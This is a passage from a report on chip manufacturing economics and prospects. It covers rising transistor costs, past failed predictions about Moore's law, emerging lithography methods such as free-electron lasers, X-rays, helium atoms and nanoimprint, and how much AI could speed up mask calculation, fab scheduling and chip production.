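| N5 | 2020 | $17,000 | 137 million | $1.76 |
| N3 | 2022 | $20,000 | 224 million | $1.26 |
| N2 | 2025 | $30,000 | about 260 million | $1.63 |

The price moves up and down, partly because the estimates were made at different points in each node's life. Over ten years it fell by about a sixth, compared with about 90% or more at the old rate.

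Zvi Or-Bach, who runs a company that develops stacked chips, argued in 2014 that cost per transistor had stopped falling at 28 nm, and he reports that Google's Milind Shah confirmed this at a conference in 2023. *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?* (Patel and Ahmad, 2022) also declared Moore's law dead in economic terms.

Bajarin (2026), in *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, thinks the cost per transistor is now rising. Counting only working dies of the size AI processors need, he estimates that a billion transistors cost about $5.40 at N5 and $11 at A16. The N5 figure is plausible. If a $17,000 wafer yields 27 good dies with 104 billion transistors each, as in the earlier example of a clean process, a billion transistors cost about $6. Among his reasons for the increase are that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost $16 billion at N5 and costs $28 billion to $30 billion at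 N2 and A16, and that chipmakers can reuse fewer of their old machines. The A16 figure is much less certain, and Bajarin is more confident that the cost is rising than he is in the exact figures.

In a talk reported by Cadence, a maker of chip design software, Greg Yeric of ARM traced all the graphs of rising transistor costs to a single consultancy's model. Several independent estimates now also suggest that these costs are rising, but they still rely on guesses about what foundries pay and charge.

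Rising transistor costs are unlikely to stop progress in AI chips soon. The two logic dies in a Blackwell cost roughly $1,300 at the prices above, while Nvidia sells the finished processor for tens of thousands of dollars. If transistors became twice as expensive, Nvidia would have to raise its price by only a few per cent. Makers of cheap phones can't absorb a doubling in transistor cost, so they will probably stay on older nodes for longer. AI companies would then have to pay for a larger share of each new process.

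That process also takes far more research than it used to. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb divided chip companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers. By 2014, it took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep up with Moore's law, which meant increasing the number of transistors per chip by about 35% a year in both periods. Research productivity had fallen by almost 7% a year, which halves it every decade.

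The decline in research productivity depends on measuring progress in percentages. That seems fair because customers notice percentage gains, even though a doubling today adds billions of transistors and a doubling in 1971 added a few thousand. The companies' research budgets also cover more than shrinking transistors, which may exaggerate the decline. Since 2014 density has grown more slowly while spending has continued to rise, so productivity has probably fallen further. Chipmakers can sustain rising research costs as long as their sales grow as fast. The AI boom has made that easy for TSMC, and a long slump would make it much harder.

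### Fifty years of wrong predictions

People in the industry have often predicted that optical lithography or Moore's law would soon end. The best-documented cases include a 1972 paper by Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead of Caltech, the forecasts that Rebecca Henderson collected in a 1995 history of optical lithography, and a 1999 article in *Science* by Intel's Paul Packan. Ho and colleagues describe a failed forecast about leakage, and IRDS (2016), an industry roadmap, contains a more recent prediction.

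| Date | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Transistor channels can't get much shorter than 250 nm | Lower voltages and more precise doping took them past this in the late 1990s |
| Around 1980 | Optical lithography will fail near 1,000 nm | Lenses and resists improved, and wavelengths became shorter |
| 1997 | DUV will soon need a successor | Water and multipatterning kept it at the leading edge until 2018 |
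| 1999 | Nobody knows how to shrink transistors much beyond the 100 nm generation | Strained silicon (2003), hafnium-based insulators (2007) and fins (2011) solved the main problems |
| Early 2000s | Leakage will use most of a processor's power by the late 2000s | A 2014 study put it below 2%, and fins reduced leakage by orders of magnitude |
| 2014 | Cost per transistor has stopped falling at 28 nm | Largely correct |
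| 2016 | The main dimensions will stop shrinking around 2024 | Nearly correct for gate pitch, but density kept rising |

Henderson's explanation of why early forecasts failed still seems the best one. Forecasters usually calculated the limit correctly for the equipment they knew, but assumed that everything else would stay the same. Then someone improved the lens or the resist, or customers learned to accept a shallower depth of focus. Today's figure of 16 to 18 nm for EUV in production is the same kind of limit, because it assumes present resists and doses. Better equipment would not remove the limit set by tunnelling below 5 nm, which comes from how electrons behave in silicon.

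The list is also less one-sided than it looks. The last two predictions were mostly right, and so were the engineers who expected Dennard scaling to end. Optimists also made large mistakes. Around 2000, Intel expected processors to reach 10 gigahertz within about a decade, and most still run at roughly half that speed. People like to retell stories about experts who wrongly announced the end of Moore's law, but they soon stop mentioning correct predictions of a limit because those become textbook facts.

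Many of the ways chipmakers got past earlier limits can't be repeated on the same scale. For example, supply voltage can't fall sevenfold again in ordinary transistors. A silicon sheet at Intel's 3 nm limit is only five or six repeats of the crystal pattern thick. New ideas such as stacking may replace the old ones, but past successes don't guarantee that the next idea will arrive in time or be affordable.

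Engineers have found a way past nearly every specific obstacle so far, which is good evidence that chips will still be improving in 2035 but much weaker evidence of how fast. Transistor density grew by an average of 29% a year between 1971 and 2024, and under the current roadmaps it would grow by 7% to 10% a year.

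## Which new manufacturing methods are being tried, and what could they change?

Most proposals for new chipmaking methods concern lithography. The least radical ones keep ASML's machines and change only the light source. The others would print circuit patterns with shorter-wavelength light, atoms, electrons or stamps.

### Accelerators instead of tin droplets

xLight, a Californian start-up chaired by Intel's former chief executive Pat Gelsinger, wants to make EUV light with a free-electron laser:

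1. An accelerator brings electrons almost to the speed of light.
2. The electrons fly between rows of magnets with alternating poles, which shake them from side to side and make them emit light.
3. The light pushes the electrons into thin slices one wavelength apart. The slices then emit in step, and the beam becomes enormously brighter.
4. The electrons return to the accelerator and give up most of their remaining energy, which speeds up the next ones.

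The last step should save a lot of electricity. The evidence so far comes from simulations and conceptual analysis, which Nguyen (2026) presented for xLight in *Free-Electron Lasers for Large-Scale EUV Lithography*.

One accelerator would serve many machines. *Reviving Moore's Law with an EUV FEL*, by xLight's chief executive, Kelez, shows six low-NA and four High-NA machines sharing a source, and power levels of up to 3,000 watts, compared with 600 for today's strongest source. But an accelerator outage would stop all ten machines. At 230 wafers an hour each, they make enough exposures for 115 N3 wafers, worth about $2.3 million, so a fab would lose roughly that much for every hour of downtime. It would probably want a second accelerator as a spare.

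*XLight gets federal boost for EUV source* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that ASML gives xLight some basic support but still prefers tin-based sources. ASML argues that at 1,000 watts, the acceleration of the stages and the sensitivity of the resist will limit speed more than the light does. The ratings of one older ASML machine at different doses support this, because they imply that about 10 seconds per wafer don't depend on the light. Even an infinitely bright source could therefore give no more than about 350 wafers an hour. But at a dose of 120 millijoules, the same machine would take 76 seconds per wafer, and 66 of those would depend on the light. ASML's argument is therefore convincing for today's doses but weaker for the higher ones that smaller features will need.

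xLight has attracted serious money. It raised $40 million in 2025, according to *xLight lands $40M for novel EUV source* (2025), and was seeking another $350 million in June 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *xLight EUV bet*. The same month, NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight* (2026) confirmed a federal award of $150 million for a prototype in Albany, New York. xLight plans to connect it to an ASML machine and expose wafers by 2028. The Albany research centre is still preparing its own equipment. In November it ran the first wafers through an advanced lithography machine that it has yet to qualify, as *Albany chip research center opens after its first wafer runs* (2026) reports.

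Elon Musk has also shown interest in free-electron lasers, posting "FEL, FTW" (free-electron laser, for the win), according to TrendForce's *Musk Signals Interest in FEL-EUV for Terafab* (2026). Shilov's *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech* (2026) reports that ASML turned the idea down a month later in favour of its own 1,000-watt source.

Smaller companies hope to shrink the accelerator. *Another contender emerges to challenge ASML's EUV source tech* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that Tau Systems wants to fire ultrashort laser pulses into a plasma and use the resulting wave to accelerate electrons. Inversion Semiconductor has a similar plan and talks of making chips 15 times faster. 快科技's *造芯片快15倍！美国初创公司要用X射线挑战ASML* (2026), a weak source, reports that Inversion has $500,000 from investors and shares a $750,000 government award with a national laboratory. Inversion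 admits that a test machine is years away.

Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing prefer a storage ring, in which the same electrons circulate for hours. A laser would sort the electrons into slices once, and they would emit light in step on every lap. In 2021 the researchers and German colleagues showed in *Nature* that such slices survive a full lap of a ring in Berlin. The laser had a wavelength of 1,064 nm, so slices for EUV would have to be almost 80 times finer. A Chinese start-up demonstrated a much more conventional source in October 2026. It produced 15 watts, and Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* calls it years from viability.

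Brighter sources would mainly raise output. They could also improve chips a little, because fabs could use higher doses, which reduce random errors. A working ring would give China the light source, but it would still need the mirrors.

### Wavelengths near 6.7 nm

An accelerator can produce shorter wavelengths than tin plasma does, and xLight mentions 4.5 nm and the range between 6 and 7 nm. By the Rayleigh criterion, 6.7 nm light with High-NA optics could print a half-pitch of about 4 nm, half the smallest that 13.5 nm light can print with the same optics.

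The mirrors would need new coatings, such as paired layers of lanthanum and boron, each pair 3.4 nm thick. The best laboratory mirrors of this kind reflect about 64% of the light, so 0.7% would remain after eleven reflections, compared with 2% at 13.5 nm. Each photon also carries twice the energy of one at 13.5 nm, so a joule contains half as many. A machine would therefore need about 5.5 times as much source power to deliver the same number of photons. Features half as wide also need four times as many photons per square nanometre, which would bring the total increase to 22-fold, from 600 watts to more than 13,000.

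No present plan comes close to that, so such a machine would be slow. At higher energies, the electrons that each photon frees in the resist also travel further and blur the pattern. This method would relax the limit on improvement, but at present it would reduce output.

### X-rays, for the second time

Researchers at MIT made the first working devices with X-ray lithography in 1972, and IBM built chips with it in the 1990s. These early machines had no optics. Engineers held a mask just above the wafer and shone X-rays through it, and the X-rays spread out in the gap between the mask and the wafer. The resulting blur is roughly the square root of the product of the wavelength and the gap. With 1 nm X-rays and a gap of 10 micrometres, the blur is about 100 nm. To print 12 nm features, the gap would have to be less than 150 nm, so small that almost any speck of dust would touch both the mask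 and the wafer.

The mask also had to be the same size as the chip, so a line 10 nm out of place on the mask was 10 nm out of place on the wafer. A machine that shrinks the image fourfold reduces that error to 2.5 nm. Engineers might have solved some of these problems with more time, but DUV kept improving, and chipmakers had no reason to pay for an accelerator.

The American start-up Substrate is trying X-ray lithography again. It announced its machine in October 2025, with $100 million in funding and a valuation of $1 billion. *Substrate X-Ray Lithography* (Hutcheson, 2025) compares that valuation with the combined value of ASML and TSMC, which is about two thousand times larger. Substrate keeps the technology secret, and even the size of its light source is unclear. heise online's *Chip lithography with X-rays aims to challenge ASML and TSMC* describes an accelerator inside the lithography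 machine, while SemiAnalysis describes one on the scale of a whole fab.

The most detailed outside assessment of Substrate's claims is SemiAnalysis's *How to Kill 2 Monopolies with 1 Tool* (Patel, Koch and colleagues, 2025). SemiAnalysis has worked with the company since 2022, but the analysts who checked the claims had no access to the company's confidential data.

| Measure | Substrate's claim or image | Comparison |
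|---|---|---|
| Lines | 12 nm wide, 36 nm apart | Low-NA EUV prints lines about 28 nm apart |
| Contact holes | 12 nm wide, 30 nm apart | "Very good" for one exposure |
| Overlay | At most 1.6 nm | About 0.9 nm between ASML's latest machines |
| Variation in line width across the wafer | 0.25 nm | 0.7 nm for ASML's NXE:3800E |
| Cost of a wafer | 50% lower | 25% lower in SemiAnalysis's most favourable case |

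The narrow lines are less impressive than they look, because closely spaced lines are harder to print. The contact holes are better evidence. The claimed variation in line width is so small that ordinary instruments could hardly measure it. X-rays can pass through the resist and damage the insulation of transistors underneath.

Substrate eventually wants to make wafers at a tenth of the present cost, which cheaper lithography alone cannot achieve. An N2 wafer sells for about $30,000, so the target is about $3,000. If TSMC earns its average gross margin on that wafer, producing it costs about $9,700. Savings in lithography that cut this by a quarter would still leave a cost of $7,300, more than twice the target. The rest of the saving would have to come from deposition, etching and all the other steps.

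If the machine works and costs about $40 million, as SemiAnalysis suggests, it could free fabs from waiting for ASML and let designers use fine patterns that are now too expensive. But Substrate plans to use the machines only in its own fabs, so it would also have to develop a complete leading-edge process. Its chief executive hoped to make processors within three years, which SiliconANGLE (2025) thought unlikely. Patel and colleagues put volume production at the end of the decade in the "absolute best-case scenario".

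### Helium atoms

Lace Lithography, a Norwegian start-up, prints chip features with a beam of helium atoms. The atoms have no electric charge, so they don't repel each other, and their quantum wavelength is so short that diffraction hardly matters. Cherney and Nellis reported for Reuters in March 2026 that the beam is about 0.1 nm wide, and that Lace expects to print features ten times smaller than is now possible. John Petersen of imec called the potential reduction "almost unimaginable".

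Lace has raised more than $60 million, according to Evertiq's *Atomico invests in Lace Lithography* (2026). It has prototypes and wants to install a test machine in a pilot fab around 2029, followed by commercial sales in the 2030s. The British government takes the technology seriously enough to have issued a national-security order in August on Lace's purchase of atom-beam patents from the University of Birmingham (Cabinet Office's *Acquisition of patent applications and associated know-how* (2026)).

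The molecules in the resist are larger than an atom, so a beam one atom wide prints lines wider than the beam. A tenth of the 13 nm that low-NA EUV prints is 1.3 nm, and ordinary silicon transistors could not use lines that narrow because they leak uncontrollably when their gates are shorter than about 5 nm. Lace would therefore relax the limit on improvement only if someone also invented a device that works at that size. Until then, it could help by printing present features more accurately, if it can expose wafers quickly enough.

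### Why electron beams are too slow

Electron beams have printed lines finer than 10 nm for decades. They need no mask, because a computer steers the beam or switches it on and off. Mask makers use them every day, but no fab uses them to print whole layers of advanced chips. The reason is speed:

time = electric charge per area × exposed area / beam current

A 300 mm wafer has an area of 707 cm². Suppose that the pattern covers half of it and the resist needs 100 microcoulombs per square centimetre. The beam then has to deliver 0.035 coulombs. (A lower dose would be faster, but at this one a 20 nm contact hole already receives only about 2,000 electrons, so random variation would soon become a problem.)

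| Method | Total current | Time to print one layer on a wafer |
|---|---|---|
| One fine beam | 1 nanoampere | 13 months |
| A mask writer with 262,144 beams | About 1 microampere | 10 hours |
| Low-NA EUV at 230 wafers an hour | – | 16 seconds |

To match EUV, an electron machine would need a beam current of about 2.2 milliamperes, or over two million beams of one nanoampere each. Engineers can't just put more current into each beam, because electrons repel each other and the beam spreads. The machine would also have to receive the pattern as data, whereas an EUV machine projects it from a mask. At one bit for every 5 nm square, a wafer needs 2.8 × 10¹⁵ bits, so the computer would have to send 180 terabits a second.

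The Dutch company Mapper spent most of two decades developing a machine with thousands of electron beams. It went bankrupt in 2018, and ASML bought its patents. A Russian project now hopes to expose a wafer in five minutes instead of two weeks, according to TechRadar's *Russian startup claims five-minute wafer production*. That would still be 19 times slower than ASML's machines. The project has built and tested the electron source but not the complete machine.

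Electron beams make more sense for small batches, where a set of masks would cost more than the chips. That is roughly the market of the American company Multibeam, which raised $31 million. Using electron beams this way would make prototypes cheaper without changing either limit much.

### Stamps

In nanoimprint lithography, a machine puts droplets of liquid resist on the wafer, presses a patterned stamp into them, hardens the resist with ultraviolet light and peels the stamp off. Stamping needs no fine optics and very little electricity, so the machine can be much cheaper than an EUV one. Canon began selling such a machine in 2023 for lines as narrow as 14 nm. It has reported promising results, with about 80 to 100 wafers an hour for a system with four stamps and an overlay (the alignment error between layers) of around 3 nm.

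Defects are the main difficulty. A dust particle under the stamp holds it away from the wafer over an area much larger than the particle. It can also scratch the stamp, which then repeats the flaw on every chip it prints afterwards. If one imprinted layer added 0.1 killer defects per square centimetre to a process that already has 0.1, the yield of an 8 cm² AI processor would fall from 45% to 20%. Memory chips tolerate defects better because they have many spare cells, which is why memory makers have shown the most interest.

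Optical chips are also easier to make with nanoimprint, since their features are large. *Chinese startup claims photonic chip production without DUV lithography* (Uko, 2026) reports that China's Prinano has produced them on 200 mm wafers and claims to have cut costs by 90%. But *Chinese start-up says its nanoimprint tech can produce optical chips without DUV* (Liu, 2026) reports a debate about volumes, yields and whether the method suits other chips. Nanoimprint could raise output by taking over some memory layers from EUV machines, though it would not make logic chips much better.

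### Polymers that arrange themselves

Some long molecules have two halves that repel each other like oil and water. Because the halves are joined, a film of these molecules forms alternating stripes when heated, and the length of the molecules sets the spacing. A fab prints a coarse or ragged guide pattern, lets the stripes form along it, and etches away every other one.

Self-assembly works only for regular patterns, and sometimes two stripes merge or fork, as ridges do in a fingerprint. A single fork can ruin a chip, so the method is most promising for tidying up lines that EUV has already printed. Patel and colleagues expect Intel to use it alongside High-NA at 14A. Self-assembly could also save machine time. If a fab could print rough lines at 30 millijoules instead of good ones at 60, an older ASML machine would expose about 60% more wafers. Extra baking and etching would offset some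 of the benefit, but fabs have more suppliers for that equipment.

### Chips that compute differently

Other researchers want to get more computing from each wafer by changing how the chip computes. AI models spend most of their time multiplying numbers and adding the results. An analogue chip can do this with very little switching. It stores each number of the model as the conductance of a tiny device and applies a voltage. The current through the device is the conductance multiplied by the voltage, and currents that flow into the same wire add up.

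IBM described a chip of this kind in *Nature* in 2023. It performed up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule, about four times as many as Nvidia's H100 does with 8-bit numbers. But IBM needed five chips to run a speech model with 45 million parameters. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters would need 110,000 chips, and the signals between them would also use energy.

Photonic chips do similar arithmetic with light. In 2025 the American company Lightmatter reported in *Nature* that its processor ran ordinary AI models at 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, using about 80 watts. That is impressive for an optical computer, but at 0.8 trillion operations per joule it is less efficient than the H100, which performs 1.4 trillion. Converting numbers to light and back uses much of the energy.

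Aifer and colleagues propose a broader class of "physics-based" chips. Digital circuits use energy to suppress noise and to make signals flow in only one direction. A physics-based chip would instead make use of noise and two-way signal flow, for example by letting thermal noise supply the random numbers that some AI methods need. A multiplication that takes tens to hundreds of transistors in a digital chip might then take a handful of components.

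The paper also gives Amdahl's law as the main reason for caution. A special chip that takes over a share x of the work can speed up the whole task by at most a factor of 1/(1 − x). If it takes over 80% of the work, the maximum speedup is fivefold, however fast the chip is. The same reasoning applies to energy.

These devices would mainly ease the limit on improvement. They could also increase output slightly, since IBM's chip uses a 14 nm process and optical components are too large to benefit from EUV. But silicon fabs still make them by depositing, printing and etching layers, and a complete system also needs digital processors, memory and packaging.

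### From a demonstration to volume production

EUV provides a rough yardstick for how long all this might take.

| Stage | EUV reached it in | Further years until phones with EUV-made chips | New methods at a similar stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First images | 1986 | 33 | Helium atoms |
| Working prototype from a research programme | 2001 | 18 | Substrate's X-rays |
| Machines at outside research centres | 2006 | 13 | Canon's nanoimprint |

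The newcomers could be faster than EUV was. Chipmakers didn't need EUV for much of its development, while today they would pay a great deal for more capacity. Changing an existing machine also takes less time than developing a new kind. High-NA machines kept EUV's light source and used familiar resists, and Intel was using its first one in volume production two and a half years after receiving it at the end of 2023.

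xLight lies somewhere in between. It can use existing machines, but the light source was the part that delayed EUV most. ASML's tin source needed nine years to get from one watt in 2010 to chips in shops. If xLight's prototype exposes wafers in 2028 as planned, an equally long wait would last until 2037, and a wait as short as High-NA's would end around 2031. Kelez includes production systems in a roadmap that ends in 2030, which looks too early. None of these methods is likely to add much to the supply of AI chips before then.

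Comparing new methods with EUV also makes their prospects look too good, because EUV succeeded. The X-ray, electron and ion methods that the industry ranked above it in 1997 have never printed advanced chips in volume.

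## Can AI speed up chip manufacturing?

AI could raise chip output without a new way of printing chips, by getting more from existing fabs or helping to build new ones sooner. It helps most with work that is mostly calculation, such as designing chips, preparing masks, scheduling wafers and searching test data for the causes of defects. It helps less with physical work such as etching films, polishing mirrors and pouring foundations, which takes time even when it is well planned.

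### Calculating the masks

Computational lithography is the calculation of the deliberate distortions in a mask's pattern. It is by far the largest computing task in chip manufacturing, according to Mukhopadhyay, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Transforming Computational Lithography with AC and AI*. The software works in a loop:

1. It divides the outlines of all the shapes on the mask into short segments.
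2. It simulates how the mask would diffract the light and how the resist would respond, which predicts the printed pattern.
3. It measures how far each printed edge would be from its intended place.
4. It moves the segments to reduce these errors, but rejects any move that would make the mask impossible to manufacture.
5. It repeats the simulation with the new shapes until the errors are small enough.

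The team, from Nvidia and imec, moved this work from ordinary processors to Nvidia's. Simulating the image takes about half the time, so speeding up that step alone could at most double the overall speed. They therefore rewrote the geometric steps too, which made the whole calculation 34 times faster on average. They also trained a neural network to predict the finished mask. Its guess gave the loop a better starting point and halved the number of repetitions, which made the calculation another 1.7 times faster, or 57 times in total. AI in the narrow sense therefore contributed only about an eighth of the gain on a logarithmic scale. (The figure leaves out the time needed to train the network.)

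The researchers then used some of the saved time to improve the masks. The conventional calculation assumed perfect focus, but wafers are never perfectly flat. The new calculation also corrected for slightly out-of-focus images, and was still 24 times faster than the conventional one. When imec printed test patterns with a low-NA EUV machine, the depth of focus grew from 59 to 80 nm, and the average error in line width fell from 3.7 to 3.0 nm.

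These are real improvements on silicon, but they came from the focus correction rather than AI. At perfect focus, the old and new masks printed about equally well. The layouts covered only 22 mm², a small fraction of a large processor's area. Nvidia sells both the software and the chips that run it.

### Why the fab does not become 57 times faster

A chipmaker needs this calculation once for each new or revised mask, not for every wafer. Suppose that it takes two weeks for a new chip, and that the wafers then take the longest times given earlier, 20 weeks in the fab and six in packaging and testing. (The example leaves out the time to make the masks themselves.)

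| Stage | Old calculation | 57 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Mask calculation | 14 days | 6 hours |
| Wafer processing | 140 days | 140 days |
| Packaging and testing | 42 days | 42 days |
| Total | 196 days | About 182 days |

The first chips arrive 7% sooner. Even an instant calculation would save only a few more hours, and repeat orders would gain nothing because their masks already exist. The fab would also produce no more wafers than before.

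Better masks could also increase output by reducing the number of exposures each wafer needs. The test patterns included lines only 28 nm apart, printed in one exposure. If a fab could replace two EUV exposures with one on a single layer, an N3 wafer would need 19 exposures instead of 20, and the same machines could process about 5% more wafers.

Software can save more time by catching design errors before manufacturing begins. In *Between Spark and Silicon*, Wang cites a 2024 industry survey in which only 14% of chip projects succeeded on their first manufacturing attempt. A chip that needs a second attempt has to repeat much of the fabrication process. Preventing that could save up to 26 weeks, compared with two weeks for the faster mask calculation in the example.

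Wang also calculates how much AI could shorten a whole chip project, from specification to tested chip. In his three scenarios, writing the design is two to eight times faster and checking it is 1.3 to four times faster, but manufacturing is at most 1.1 times faster. The whole project takes 14% to 50% less time. He chose these inputs to illustrate the arithmetic, not to make a forecast, but the results show why the whole project speeds up much less than the design work.

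### How much more can a fab produce?

Wang cites gains of 3% to 5% in equipment throughput from using AI in fab operations. The figure comes from McKinsey's *Revolutionizing semiconductor fab operations with AI* (August 2026), which lists it as a "typical impact" of generative AI on manufacturing. McKinsey doesn't name any fabs or explain how it measured the gain, so the figure is best read as a consultancy's estimate. Wang also warns that a faster machine may not speed up the whole fab, because wafers may wait longer at the next machine.

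There is better evidence for using AI in scheduling. Whenever a machine becomes free, the fab must choose which waiting group of wafers to process next. A good choice for that machine may leave another idle or overloaded days later. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* explains that the effect on the whole fab becomes visible only after thousands of decisions, which makes it hard for an AI system to learn which ones were good.

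*Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs* (Stöckermann, Südfeld et al., 2025) tested AI scheduling on a simulation based on a real fab with more than 1,000 machines. Throughput rose by up to 1% and lateness fell by up to 4%. The gains were several times larger on the simplified models that researchers often use, partly because experts had already tuned the real fab's rules for each group of machines, so the AI had less to improve. Results from simple simulations therefore probably exaggerate what AI can do in a working fab.

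Companies that sell scheduling software report larger gains. Potter (2022), presenting for the software company Flexciton, reported that one group of lithography machines at Seagate, a disk drive maker, processed 9.4% more batches of wafers in live production, partly because the software moved masks less often. Flexciton (2025) claims increases of 6% to 8% for whole fabs. An improvement in live production is more convincing than one in simulation, but these are the vendor's own figures, and vendors rarely present customers' disappointing results.

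Chipmakers publish less about inspection, process control and yield, because their yields are trade secrets. Semiconductor Engineering's *Powering Efficiency* describes two methods that could shorten yield learning, but gives no figures for the gain. Virtual process models simulate how steps interact, so engineers can discard poor ideas before testing them on wafers. Virtual metrology estimates a measurement from a machine's sensor data, which lets a fab check wafers it has no time to measure. SEMI's *From Hype to Impact* (2025), a white paper from the chip equipment industry with several contributors who sell such systems, predicts improvements of up to 20% in yield and machine uptime, but only if fabs overcome the usual obstacles to introducing AI.

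AI may also reduce testing. Wang describes a study at the chipmaker NXP that proposed dropping 42% to 74% of the individual tests for some chips. The time saved could be much smaller if the dropped tests were short, and NXP would have to make sure it didn't ship more defective chips.

A 5% gain across a whole fab would be valuable. TSMC should have capacity for about 270,000 N3 and N2 wafers a month at the end of 2026, so a 5% gain would add 13,500 wafers a month. Building that much new capacity would cost about $7.6 billion, based on Electrek's estimate. But if demand for AI chips, measured in gigawatts, keeps growing 1.8-fold a year, it will absorb a 5% increase in about a month.

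### The feedback argument

Some researchers expect much larger effects once AI can do most of the work of engineers and, with robots, of factory workers. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought make this case in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They argue that AI could speed up its own progress by writing better AI software, developing better chip technology, or helping to produce more chips. Each would lead to more or better AI, which could then do more of the same work.

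Improving the technology requires experiments, and producing more chips requires robots, factories and machines as well. Both therefore have longer delays than improving software.

Whether the feedback loop between AI and chip progress accelerates depends on how large a further gain each gain produces. Suppose that 1% more AI labour makes chip progress 0.5% faster, and that 1% more chip progress yields 0.8% more AI labour. An initial 1% gain in AI labour then leads to a further gain of 0.4% (0.5 × 0.8), the next round adds 0.16%, and the gains shrink toward zero. If the product were above one, each round would be larger than the last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to AI progress as a whole, and roughly estimates that the loops are still too weak to sustain an acceleration but seem to be getting stronger.

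Falling research productivity makes it harder to sustain a feedback loop in which AI improves chip technology and better chips improve AI, though AI could do a great deal of research. AI would probably improve chip designs sooner than transistors, because much of the design work happens on computers and better designs don't need new fabs.

The case for a production loop depends on robots. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) assumes an AI that can do human intellectual work and can therefore control robots. Binder says current systems are not close to this. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. Factories could then build their own robot workers, so a shortage of people would no longer limit how much of its output the economy could usefully reinvest.

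Binder used US government tables of what 402 industries bought from each other in 2017 to estimate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. Its physical output could double about every year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included. Growth would start slowly because few of the necessary robots exist. The first doubling would take several years for total output and about four years for electricity generation.

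Binder's calculation is useful because it assumes no new technology, but it reveals little about chips. Industry-level tables can't show whether one product, such as Zeiss's mirrors, is holding back everything else. Binder answers a similar objection by pointing out that if humans still had to do one task in 20, they could leave the other 19 and concentrate on it. That works when the missing input is ordinary labour, but extra people can't speed up the processing of a wafer, and few of them could polish an EUV mirror.

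### What still takes time

In *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, a Samsung engineer who develops AI for a fab in the United States imagines an AI that does all office work at ten times human speed. He guesses, based on his experience, that it would raise the growth of advanced chip capacity from 14% a year to between 16.8% and 18.2% over the next two or three years. After three years, capacity would have grown by up to 65% instead of 48%. He thinks humanoid robots would add little, because advanced fabs already automate almost everything except maintenance and repairs.

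Several of the delays he lists are hard to avoid. Toolmakers run new equipment for weeks or months to find faults that appear only over time. An EUV machine takes four or five months to assemble, and seven to nine including installation in the fab. Concrete needs about a month to reach full strength. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise argues that the physical work of making better chips would slow any self-improvement by AI.

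Better planning with AI can shorten some of this work. McKinsey reports that AI scheduling took two months, or 10%, off the construction of one North American fab. Process changes still have to be tested, but McKinsey says AI can cut the nine to 12 months that approval normally takes by up to 20%, mostly by using what engineers learned from earlier changes.

AI could make a larger difference in yield learning, mainly by reducing the number of rounds of experiments. Suppose a new process needs six rounds, each with 14 weeks in the fab and two weeks of analysis, for a total of 96 weeks. An AI that did the analysis instantly would reduce the total to 84 weeks. If it also chose the experiments so well that four rounds were enough, the total would fall to 56 weeks. Simulations could reduce the number of rounds further, but the engineer warns that a change at step 50 can cause a defect at step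 350, and that some problems appear only in volume production.

Long delays also don't limit output the way they limit learning. A company with enough money, builders and machines can build ten fabs at once, even if each takes three years. ASML's current plans would increase the world's stock of EUV machines by about 25% a year through 2028 without such AI, because customers are now paying for more. The engineer's 14% baseline and his estimate of what AI could add both look too low for a period when the industry is trying to expand.

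Even so, Binder's growth rates seem out of reach for advanced chips before 2030. The robots would have to exist first, and new fabs would then take years to reach full output. Until then, AI will probably increase existing fabs' output by a few per cent and perhaps shorten the introduction of a new process by some months. The engineer says he would change his mind if AI could predict yields accurately without running wafers, or if it helped ASML increase its output to more than 200 EUV machines a year within two years, nearly twice as many as ASML plans for 2028.
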